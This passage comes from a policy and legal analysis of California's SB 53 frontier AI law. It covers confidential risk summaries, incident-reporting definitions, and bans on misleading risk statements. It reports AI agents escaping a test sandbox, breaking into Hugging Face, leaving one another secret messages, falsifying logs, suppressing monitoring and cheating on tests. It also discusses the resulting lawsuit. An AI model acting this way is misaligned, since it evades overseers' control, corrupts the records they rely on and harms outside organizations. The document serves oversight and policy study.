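Arnold and Llerena call such restrictions confusing, since assessments of nonpublic models may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security. They argue that states often lack the resources and expertise to act on that information alone, and that most of the work is done once a company has written the document. They also want clear confidentiality rules, which would have to cover every official who received a summary. Sharing summaries under such rules seems better than restricting them, because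 the reasons for keeping a company's weaknesses out of the newspapers do not justify withholding them from federal experts with security clearances.

Enforcement has a similar difficulty, because only the Attorney General can sue a company that fails to send a summary, but Cal OES is the agency that would notice. Cal OES could probably tell the Attorney General that nothing arrived, since that would not reveal the contents of any summary. But to judge whether a two-sentence summary was adequate, the Attorney General would need to see it, and might have to request a copy from the company.

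The public will not get even statistics on these summaries, because the yearly reports due from January 2027 cover only critical safety incidents and employee warnings. The reports do not have to include how many companies sent summaries, how often they sent them, or what kinds of risk they described.

### Whether the agency can use what it receives

Little is public about the staff and money that Cal OES devotes to this work. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) put the agency's proposed 2026–27 budget at $3 billion, with 1,914 positions and about $2.4 billion for grants and disaster funding. Its overview of the agency gives no separate figure for frontier AI, and the total budget isn't evidence that the agency can evaluate an argument about a model's ability to sabotage research.

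The agency has hired at least one person with relevant experience, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others. There appears to be no public guidance on what a summary should include, and no public count of the summaries Cal OES has received. On the default schedule, a company covered since January 2026 would have reached three reporting dates by the end of September.

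Checking a company's conclusions can take a lot of work. When METR examined how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, it had access to internal data and researchers for 11 weeks. Cal OES receives only a summary, and the Act gives it no express power to demand the full assessment. Even an expert could often only identify gaps in the summary and ask the company to fill them voluntarily.

### What a useful summary could contain

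The summaries are secret, but Anthropic's voluntary risk reports cover some of the same topics. Its 186-page August 2026 report covers the period up to July 15. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, describes four threat models, or routes to catastrophe, and notes that two of the ratings had become more severe, though none was above "low." Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence than before, partly because its models had become too good for its best tests to measure.

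In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz was at first skeptical of these reports but came to value them because Anthropic disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have withheld. His praise depends on the company not having left out the most alarming information, which an ordinary reader cannot check.

METR's reviews show that a better-informed reader can find gaps in a risk report. In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed a low risk from automating research. METR objected in its May *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. METR also noted that the report did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. A summary sent to the state can therefore be accurate about one model but omit a stronger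 one already in use.

The August report directly addressed the speed of research, but its public and private versions differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them using METR's account. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

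The difference matters because Anthropic has a threshold at a twofold speedup. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that, under Anthropic's voluntary policy, the threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. An estimate of 1.97 with wide uncertainty gives little assurance that the true figure is below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

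METR published its own estimate on the same day, November 5. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 from uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI by October, but called this a subjective estimate.

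Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the study, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

These figures are easy to confuse with staff estimates of their own speed. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That does not mean the company was improving its models 12 times faster, because researchers still have to wait for training runs and many quick experiments lead nowhere. A summary that gave only the staff figure would exaggerate the acceleration, and "less than two" alone would not show how close the company was to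 its own threshold.

Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but a much weaker reason to leave it out of a document that only a few state officials may read. Confidential summaries could therefore be more detailed than Anthropic's public report, although the Act does not require this.

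A summary of a few pages could cover the main points if it included the following information.

| Subject | What the company could include | What the public reports show |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Every frontier model in internal use, including unreleased ones, and the date staff got access | The February argument did not cover Claude Mythos Preview |
| Uses | The work that models do and the systems they can reach | Claude wrote most of the code Anthropic merged |
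| Missing safeguards | Which protections were off, for whom and for how long | Filters did not run on contractors' chats for 11 months |
| Risk estimates | A central estimate, a range and the nearest threshold | "Not yet by a factor of 2" concealed an estimate just below it |
| Weak evidence | Tests that no longer measure the models' limits | Anthropic's best research-automation tests had become too easy |
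| Disagreement | Objections from staff and outside evaluators | METR thought the models might already have crossed a threshold |

The speed of research affects how quickly every other part of an assessment goes out of date. At 1.9 times its earlier rate, a company makes as much progress between two quarterly summaries as it used to make in nearly six months, and between two yearly summaries as it used to make in almost two years. A company might still leave automated research out of its summary, because the subject matters under the Act only if it could lead to one of the listed behaviors. The company could reply to any complaint that faster research is a commercial matter.

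### Proposals for independent checks

In September 2026, Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* directed the state's Government Operations Agency, in consultation with Cal OES, to consider independent verification of frameworks, transparency reports and the "risk assessments" that companies must file. The agency was also to consider placing independent verification organizations inside laboratories to carry out periodic audits. The order's wording overstates the current duty, because companies have to file only summaries of the assessments they choose or have promised to do.

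The agency's recommendations came out in November. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include state baseline standards, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and transparency into automated AI research. Testing during development would matter most for internal use, because an outside organization could examine a model before staff relied on it, without waiting for the company to decide that an assessment was appropriate. None of these recommendations could bind a company unless the Legislature passed a new law.

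## Deciding whether an incident must be reported to the state

The internal-use summaries sent to Cal OES on a schedule describe what might go wrong. The Act also requires every frontier developer, large or small, to notify the agency of any "critical safety incident" that has occurred. The term is narrowly defined, and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 shows how hard the definition can be to apply.

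### The four kinds of incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, while the fourth, deception of the developer, requires none but has several other conditions. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | What must happen | Needs a report | Does not need a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or tampering | Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, which results in death or bodily injury | Thieves use a stolen model to sabotage a factory and injure one worker | Thieves copy an unreleased model but have not yet hurt anyone |
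| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | A virus made with a model's expert help kills 200 people | A model helps someone build a conventional bomb that kills 60 people |
| Loss of control | The loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury | An agent ignores a shutdown order at a chemical plant, and the leak injures two people | An agent ignores a shutdown order and destroys $900 million worth of data |
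| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | A coding agent falsifies its logs to hide that it has disabled the system that keeps it contained | The same agent does this in a test that invites it to |

In the theft and loss-of-control categories, an injury to one person is enough to require a report, even if it is a minor one such as a broken finger. Property damage does not count in either category, so the agent that destroyed $900 million worth of data would not require a report.

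The theft category can also delay a warning for months. If thieves copied a model's weights in March and used them to injure someone in September, the developer would not have to report the theft until September, and the state would lose six months in which it could have prepared.

It is unclear how much harm must occur before an incident is reportable as catastrophic harm. Suppose an attacker releases a pathogen made with a model's help, and it kills 12 people but could have killed thousands. Arnold and Llerena read this category as requiring harm above the Act's thresholds for a catastrophic risk. A court could also decide that the risk materialized when the attack took place, and that any resulting harm counts. The second reading fits the Legislature's finding that timely reports help the government respond to emerging threats, and a cautious developer would follow it.

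The whistleblower chapter's theft category also includes thefts of model weights that damage property without injuring anyone, but this wider definition does not expand what a developer must report.

### Deadlines and contents

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of "discovering" it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

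The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If a developer learned that thieves had copied its weights and planned to use them in an attack the next day, the theft would not qualify because it would not yet have injured anyone. Read literally, the Act would not require the developer to warn the police. Any sensible company would warn them anyway, and other laws might require it.

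The reporting form only has to ask for the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it was associated with internal use. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to. The Act encourages but does not require reports about foundation models below the compute threshold.

Members of the public can report incidents through the same mechanism. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review those from the public. A company hacked by a model could use this route, but it would rarely know whether the model had deceived its developer, because the evidence would be in the developer's records.

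Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymized report on incidents each year. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If only one or two incidents qualify in a year, the agency may have trouble describing them without identifying the company.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

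On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. The company had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours.

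On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. It had been testing how well they could hack, in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack within the test, but nobody had told them to leave the environment or attack another company.

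In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organization, published an investigation of the incident. According to Mission Local, they found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had limited the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded.

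### Applying the definition

In July, Arnold and Llerena ruled out the three categories that require harm, because the intrusion injured nobody and the known financial damage was limited. The remaining category, deception, applies only if four conditions are all met.

One requirement is that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. In July, it was uncertain whether they had. The models had tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but Arnold and Llerena noted that the models might simply have used every available means of solving the task, and the public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did. The faked logs make the case for deception much stronger. Developers rely on logs to see what their agents have done, so it is hard to describe falsifying them as merely an unusual way to solve a problem.

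The deception must also have been used to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The models got past a control when they left the test environment, but they did it by exploiting a software flaw, which is not necessarily deceptive. Altering the logs fits this condition better if the agents did it to keep OpenAI from noticing their actions. To settle this, the state would need to know when the agents altered the logs and what the changes concealed.

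The deception must have taken place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability on a specific task, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that it was meant to elicit deception or a real attack on an outside company. They considered this condition arguably met. KQED reported that the Act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the behavior in question.

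An earlier test of Anthropic's Mythos shows why the exclusion's wording matters. According to KQED, a researcher challenged the model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did both, then found a way to reach the wider internet. The test was designed to elicit the escape but arguably not the internet access. If the exclusion covered everything a model did during an evaluation, a developer would never have to report deception in a test, however far the model exceeded its instructions.

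The last condition is that the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk." Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest to satisfy. Being better at cyberattacks makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI, and an intrusion with limited losses falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

One can reasonably argue that the incident did increase catastrophic risk, even though no catastrophe occurred. The Act's list of catastrophic behaviors includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control, and the models did both in one event. Hundreds of agents also cooperated in the attack, which suggests that they could do more damage than a single agent. But the Act does not specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk, which could be an earlier model or the developer's previous estimate. A company that had already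 rated its model as highly dangerous could argue that the incident only confirmed that rating and did not increase the risk.

Given the August findings, the intrusion probably met the conditions on deception and the type of test, and it may have met the condition on controls. Whether OpenAI had to report it depends mostly on how much evidence of increased risk the Act requires. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the same uncertainty applies to their laws.

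### The August 10 hearing

On August 10, 2026, the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the intrusion. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, testified that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. In the quoted remark, Snow did not say which condition was missing. He testified before METR and Redwood published their findings about the faked logs, so his testimony does not show how Cal OES would assess the fuller evidence.

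A California Legislature analysis of the bill supports a narrow reading, because it refers to reports of incidents "that have materialized" from the use of developers' models. But the analysis is only a summary, and the enacted definition of deception does not require any harm to have occurred.

If OpenAI did have to report, its deadline had probably passed by the August 10 hearing. If the reporting period began with the company's July 21 announcement, the report was due by August 5. The period might have begun earlier, because it starts when a company discovers an incident, and the Act does not specify whether discovery means seeing the first warning sign, understanding what happened, or concluding that the event meets the definition. Under the last reading, a company could postpone its deadline by investigating slowly.

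The committee's chair, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the Act's reporting thresholds when it passed. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the Act. The public cannot easily find out, because the reports are confidential.

Senator Wiener at first defended the Act. In July he told KQED that it was still strong and described it as a bill that the governor would sign, but acknowledged that the work was not finished. By September, he was telling Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. Early that month, he joined New York Assemblymember Alex Bores and Illinois Representative Daniel Didech, who had also written their states' frontier AI laws, in calling on AI companies to agree on a pace of development that third parties could verify. The three called the intrusion a "warning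 shot" (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026) and said the pact should not replace government action.

The problem appeared to be wider than one failed test. Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI systems had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' production systems. Reuters also linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. According to Mission Local, the Act did not cover these incidents either. KQED had pointed out in July that other developers' models could have escaped without the developers saying so.

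An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies about the Hugging Face intrusion. California's attorney general later subpoenaed the company, as CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. But if a company can lawfully keep a similar event secret, the state cannot rely on publicity to prompt an investigation.

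### Whether the rule demands too much knowledge

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that a developer may need a full investigation to learn whether an event is reportable. The developer has to decide whether its model practiced deception and whether the danger has increased, even though reports are meant to help the government answer such questions. The report must also explain why the event qualifies, so the developer cannot simply report that something worrying has happened and that it does not yet know the cause.

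The intrusion supports this criticism. The public evidence of faked logs appeared more than a month after OpenAI's announcement, longer than the 15 days the Act allows for a report. It also came from outside investigators whom OpenAI chose to let in.

OpenAI had its own records throughout, so it may have known much earlier what the investigators later published. A developer with good monitoring is better able to apply the definition than the public is. But if a model has falsified its logs, the developer's records may be unreliable in the cases that the deception category covers. A developer that monitors its agents poorly is also less likely to discover a reportable incident.

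"Materially increased catastrophic risk" is partly a matter of judgment, so more evidence would not settle every case. A developer that files a report in effect states that its model has become more dangerous in a way that matters under the law. That statement could undermine its case for releasing the model, so the developer has a reason to decide that the risk has not increased enough to require a report.

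A Cal OES spokesperson answered the criticism by telling Mission Local, correctly, that the Act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." If criminals tricked an AI company's payroll department into sending them money, the state's frontier AI specialists would learn nothing useful from a report. A rule that covered such events could also bury important reports among hundreds of routine ones.

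Arnold and Llerena do not propose reporting every cybersecurity incident, so the reply does not answer their criticism. Frontier models attacked an outside company without instructions, which is much closer to the dangers that led to the Act than a payroll fraud is. The Legislature's findings describe reporting as a way for the government to respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Cal OES may have applied the definition correctly, but if so, the definition does not serve this purpose well.

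### Wider triggers and their costs

The Act gives Cal OES no power to widen the definition, so a broader reporting duty would need new legislation. California's September 18 executive order called for recommendations on covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents," including those that large developers had recently reported. In November, the governor announced recommendations that included expanded incident reporting, but the announcement did not include a new definition. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

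Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, or expose failures of safety or security. Deception could still trigger a report, but the developer would not have to show deception for an incident to be reportable. The table compares these proposals with a narrower option, which would require a report whenever a model enters an outside organization's systems without permission.

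| Trigger | Would it cover the Hugging Face intrusion? | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights without harm | No, since no weights are known to have been stolen | Few reports, but they would contain sensitive details about security |
| Loss of control without harm | Probably | The term needs a definition that companies can apply |
| Unexpected or advanced ability in a dangerous field | Yes | Developers would have to judge what is unexpected |
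| Failure of safety or security | Yes | Could include many minor faults, and companies might test less |
| Unauthorized access to an outside system | Yes | Would miss dangerous behavior that stays inside the company |

The number of reports could grow quickly if a trigger covered every failure. Suppose five companies each run 5 million agent tasks a month, and one task in 10,000 involves an attempt to get around a restriction. Cal OES would then have to review 2,500 reports a month. Such behavior is not rare in testing, as Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

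Definitions could also take years to settle. Commenting on a proposed federal framework for AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that there is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control. It compared the problem of defining "critical safety incident" to that faced under a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed. Basing the reporting requirement on an observable event would avoid some of this difficulty, because a developer can usually establish that its model entered another company's systems long before it can explain why.

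Companies might also respond to a wider reporting duty by testing less or examining the results less closely. OpenAI proposed in August that developers monitor their models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, which would reduce that problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine less serious events into anonymized, periodic reports, so that finding a problem does not automatically expose them to punishment. For urgent events, a developer could send a brief notice at once and a full account after containing the damage.

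They would also give officials the power to demand details and investigate. After the intrusion, they wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had received, how long OpenAI took to detect the attack, and whether it had seen similar behavior before. The Act's short form requires none of this information. With a wider trigger but without this power, officials would learn of more incidents but still depend on the developer to explain how serious they were.

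## Avoiding false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk

The Act lets developers choose their own tests and often how much to publish, but it does forbid them to mislead people. Section 22757.12(e) of the Act, in the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" on two subjects:

- No frontier developer may make one about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or its management of that risk.
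- No large frontier developer may make one about its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework.

Neither ban applies to a statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances.

A single statement can break both bans. If a large developer claims that its safety board reviews every model, as its framework requires, but the board has not met for a year, the company is misleading people about both its risk management and its compliance. A false claim to have followed a voluntary policy, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, would probably break only the first ban, because the claim is about how the company manages catastrophic risk but the policy is not the framework the law requires.

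Manipulation alone is not a catastrophic risk under the Act, so a company that lied about its model's ability to manipulate voters would not normally break the ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But if the company's framework included tests for manipulation, falsely claiming to have run them could still break the separate ban on false or misleading statements about following the framework.

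### Materiality and good faith

The Act does not define "materially." As with a "material" risk, the usual legal test is whether something is important enough to affect a decision. Suppose a company's threshold for biological risk is a test score of 80 percent. Reporting 62 percent when the true score was 61 would be a harmless mistake. Reporting 78 percent when the true score was 81 would be an error of only three points, but it would hide that the model had crossed the threshold.

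A statement can mislead by what it leaves out, even if every word is true. "Materially" most naturally applies to misleading statements as well as false ones, so a trivial omission does not break the law. It is less clear whose judgment of materiality counts. A flaw in a test for dangerous biological capabilities might matter to a biosecurity researcher but not to a customer who wants help with spreadsheets. The Legislature found that both the government and the public need accurate information, so a company should not assume that only its customers' concerns are material.

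The exception applies only if a developer's statement was both made in good faith and reasonable. Good faith depends on what the speaker honestly believed, and reasonableness depends on whether there was an adequate basis for the statement. A chief executive who sincerely declares a model safe without looking at the test results is acting in good faith but not reasonably. An executive who repeats a claim that the published tests support, while hiding an internal result that refutes it, is not acting in good faith, even though an outsider could reasonably have said the same thing.

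The exception requires a statement to be both made in good faith and reasonable to believe, so it protects honest mistakes, which are common in a young science. A team that tested a model carefully and published a score, then discovered that a software fault had distorted it, would have a good defense. If good faith were enough, a company could protect itself by keeping its spokespeople ignorant or avoiding tests that might give unwelcome answers. The good-faith requirement is still needed, because otherwise a company could defend a deliberate lie by showing that an outsider could reasonably have believed it.

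The Act does not specify whose belief counts when different people in a company know different things. Suppose a spokesperson tells a reporter that no one has got past a model's safeguards, unaware that the company's testers did so last week. The spokesperson acted in good faith, but it was probably unreasonable for the company to make the claim without asking the testers. In California, whoever relies on an exception usually has to prove it applies, so the company would probably need records of what it checked before making the statement.

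### Posts, interviews, testimony and investor filings

The Act's other disclosure rules each concern a particular document, but the bans cover any statement, whether made in a framework, a transparency report, a blog post, a podcast interview or a private sales pitch.

Informal statements are riskier in one way because they usually leave out qualifications. Suppose a system card accurately reports that a model's safeguards stop 98 percent of dangerous requests, but the chief executive tells an interviewer that nobody can get the model to help with a biological weapon. The executive's statement is false. The company could argue that the card corrected any false impression, but few people who heard the interview would have read the card.

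The bans apply to both public and confidential statements, including the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers send to Cal OES. A company would break the first ban if it told the agency that its internal agents had never evaded monitoring when it knew they had.

Section 47 of California's Civil Code generally protects testimony and other statements in legislative and court proceedings from civil liability. The Act does not specify whether its bans on false or misleading statements override that protection. An executive who knowingly lied to a legislative committee could face other consequences, including prosecution for perjury if the testimony was under oath.

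Federal securities law already prohibits material misstatements in investor filings, but those filings can also contain statements about catastrophic risk that the Act covers. Anthropic's November announcement that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research may be an example. A warning that adequately informs investors about risks to the company's value may not be enough under California's law, because the public wants to know about risks to people's lives.

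It can also be hard to tell whether a statement counts as the company's. A chief executive discussing the company's models in an interview almost certainly speaks for the company. An engineer posting from a personal account probably does not, unless the company asked for the post or repeated it.

### Applying the bans to sample statements

Suppose a company reports, "Our model scored 20 percent on our biological weapons test, far below our threshold of 45 percent." The test had 100 questions, of which the model answered 20 correctly, answered 20 incorrectly, and refused to answer 60. It was right on half the questions it attempted, so without the refusals it might have scored about 50 percent, which is above the threshold. If the company knew this and left it out, its statement would probably be materially misleading even though the reported score was accurate, and it would be hard to claim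 good faith. The company could avoid the problem by adding one sentence about the refusals. It would not need to mention flaws that could not have changed the conclusion, such as two badly worded questions.

A company that writes "Our model poses no catastrophic risk" might mean that it found no "foreseeable and material" risk, the standard in SB 53's definition, or that the model could not cause the much larger disasters described in its voluntary policy. Most readers would think there is no danger at all, which no current test can establish. The claim would be especially hard to defend if the company had tested only for biological risks. "We tested for biological and cyber risks and found no abilities above our thresholds" is safer because readers can see what the company examined.

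The first ban also applies to exaggerated warnings. A company would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk if it falsely claimed that its model could design a new pandemic virus, perhaps to impress investors or win support for rules that would burden its rivals.

Suppose a company posts online, "We expect our safeguards to prevent any serious misuse over the next year," and an attacker defeats them two months later. The forecast was wrong, but it was not necessarily misleading when the company made it, because unlikely events sometimes happen. The test is whether the company believed the forecast and had good evidence for it. If its own testers had defeated the safeguards the week before the post, the forecast would probably break the ban even if no attacker ever succeeded. If the company repeated the forecast after a successful attack, it would be making a new statement, which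 it would have to justify using what it had learned. It is uncertain whether leaving the old post online would also count as a new statement.

**"We followed our framework for this release."** This statement is false if a large developer skipped a safety board review that its framework required, and most readers would consider the review important. The company could have committed two violations, one by skipping the review and another by claiming to have followed the framework. The good-faith exception could excuse only the false claim. If the executive who made the claim relied on a signed checklist that wrongly showed the review as complete, the company might escape a penalty for the statement, but it would still have failed to follow its framework.

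The same distinction applies when a framework is ambiguous. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the Act. If a court found OpenAI's reading of its own safeguards rule wrong but honest and reasonable, the exception would protect the company's statement but not the release.

A company does not break either ban by staying silent. If it learns that its model has escaped from a test, it can refuse to answer a reporter's questions, although other parts of the Act may require it to report the incident or publish a risk assessment. But a statement it does make can be misleading because of what it leaves out. For example, "We found two minor faults in our test environment" would be misleading if the company had also found a third that let the model reach the internet.

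### California's general law on deceptive practices

California's Unfair Competition Law, which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, already restricted companies from lying about their products before the Act. It prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and in most respects it is broader than the Act's bans.

| | The Act's bans | Unfair Competition Law |
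|---|---|---|
| Subject | Catastrophic risk, its management and compliance with a framework | Any business practice |
| Test for deception | Materially false or misleading | Likely to deceive members of the public |
| Honest, reasonable mistakes | Excused | No general exception |
| Who can sue | Only the Attorney General, for the Act's civil penalty | The Attorney General, certain local prosecutors, and private parties who have lost money or property |
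| Main consequences | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Court orders, repayment of money and, in government cases, up to $2,500 per violation |

The general law can lead to a larger total penalty than the Act, even though its maximum for each violation is smaller. A misleading post might be one violation of the Act, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. If a court counted each of a million misled customers as a separate violation of the general law, the theoretical maximum would be $2.5 billion, although judges have wide discretion to impose less.

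The general law also applies to smaller frontier developers. It covers "unlawful" practices, so a violation of another statute can be the basis for a claim under it. The Attorney General could therefore use a breach of the Act to seek a court order against a company with revenues below $500 million, even though the Act provides no penalty for such a company. Private plaintiffs might try the same. Only the Attorney General can seek the Act's civil penalty, but this might not prevent someone who had lost money from asking a court to stop the violation.

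Private groups are already suing under the general law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed jointly with Public Citizen and two other nonprofits, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. It cites incidents in which AI agents acted without human direction, including unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

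### The Attorney General's case against OpenAI

In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. At the end of that month, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. In announcing the subpoena, the office said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to Cheng's *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bonta called the work a top priority.

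On November 16 the state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws in its caption, the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which deals with ending public nuisances. Neither the caption nor the eight opening paragraphs that summarize the case cite the Act. The Act could still play a role, because the state can use another law to prove an unlawful practice without suing under that law directly. But it would be wrong to call the case the first test of the Act's bans on false statements.

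The complaint does make a similar accusation. It alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately removed or omitted safeguards while experimenting with its models, failed to follow its own internal policies, and continued despite evidence that its security could not contain them. The state also says OpenAI realized it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state still has to prove these allegations.

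A company could truthfully say that it monitors its models at all times and still mislead readers who assume that people do the monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

The nuisance claim does not depend on deception, so OpenAI could lose that part of the case even if everything it had told the public was true. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or rights of a whole community. The state argues that OpenAI's testing puts any internet-connected computer at risk. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the complaint mentions power grids, hospitals, emergency infrastructure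 and financial institutions.

In its complaint, the state says OpenAI recently acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and cites this as part of its evidence of a wider problem. The state also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

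The state wants civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The Act's penalty clause provides only for a civil penalty, which may help explain why the state turned to broader laws.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. OpenAI also said it took the problem seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office. Most of this reply is about OpenAI's actions after the attack, whereas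 the deception claim is about its earlier statements. Other companies' difficulties could help OpenAI argue that it was reasonable to trust its safeguards, but its description of those safeguards could still have been false.

Under the Act, the state would first have to connect OpenAI's assurances to catastrophic risk. It could argue that they described how OpenAI prevents unsupervised cyberattacks and loss of control, which are both on the Act's list of dangerous behaviors. OpenAI could reply that it was describing ordinary computer security. Whether the exception applies could then depend on how OpenAI handled signs of trouble before the attack, which the complaint alleges it "ignored or missed." If OpenAI ignored them, it would struggle to show that its later assurances were in good faith. If it missed them, it might have believed what it said, but the state could argue that a company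 with better monitoring would have known the truth.

### Whether companies will say less

The more a company publishes about its safety work, the more statements it makes that could be wrong. A 200-page system card contains thousands of claims, far more than half a page of basic facts. The Act gives companies no special protection for publishing more than it requires, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to publish only the required information.

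The OpenAI lawsuit could strengthen that advice, because the state uses the company's own disclosures against it. Boone reports that Bonta cited an October disclosure that OpenAI's internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, along with the company's research on how hard it is to supervise more capable models. The complaint also cites OpenAI's years of warnings about AI cyberattacks as evidence that it knew the danger. Other companies might conclude that it is safer not to write such things down.

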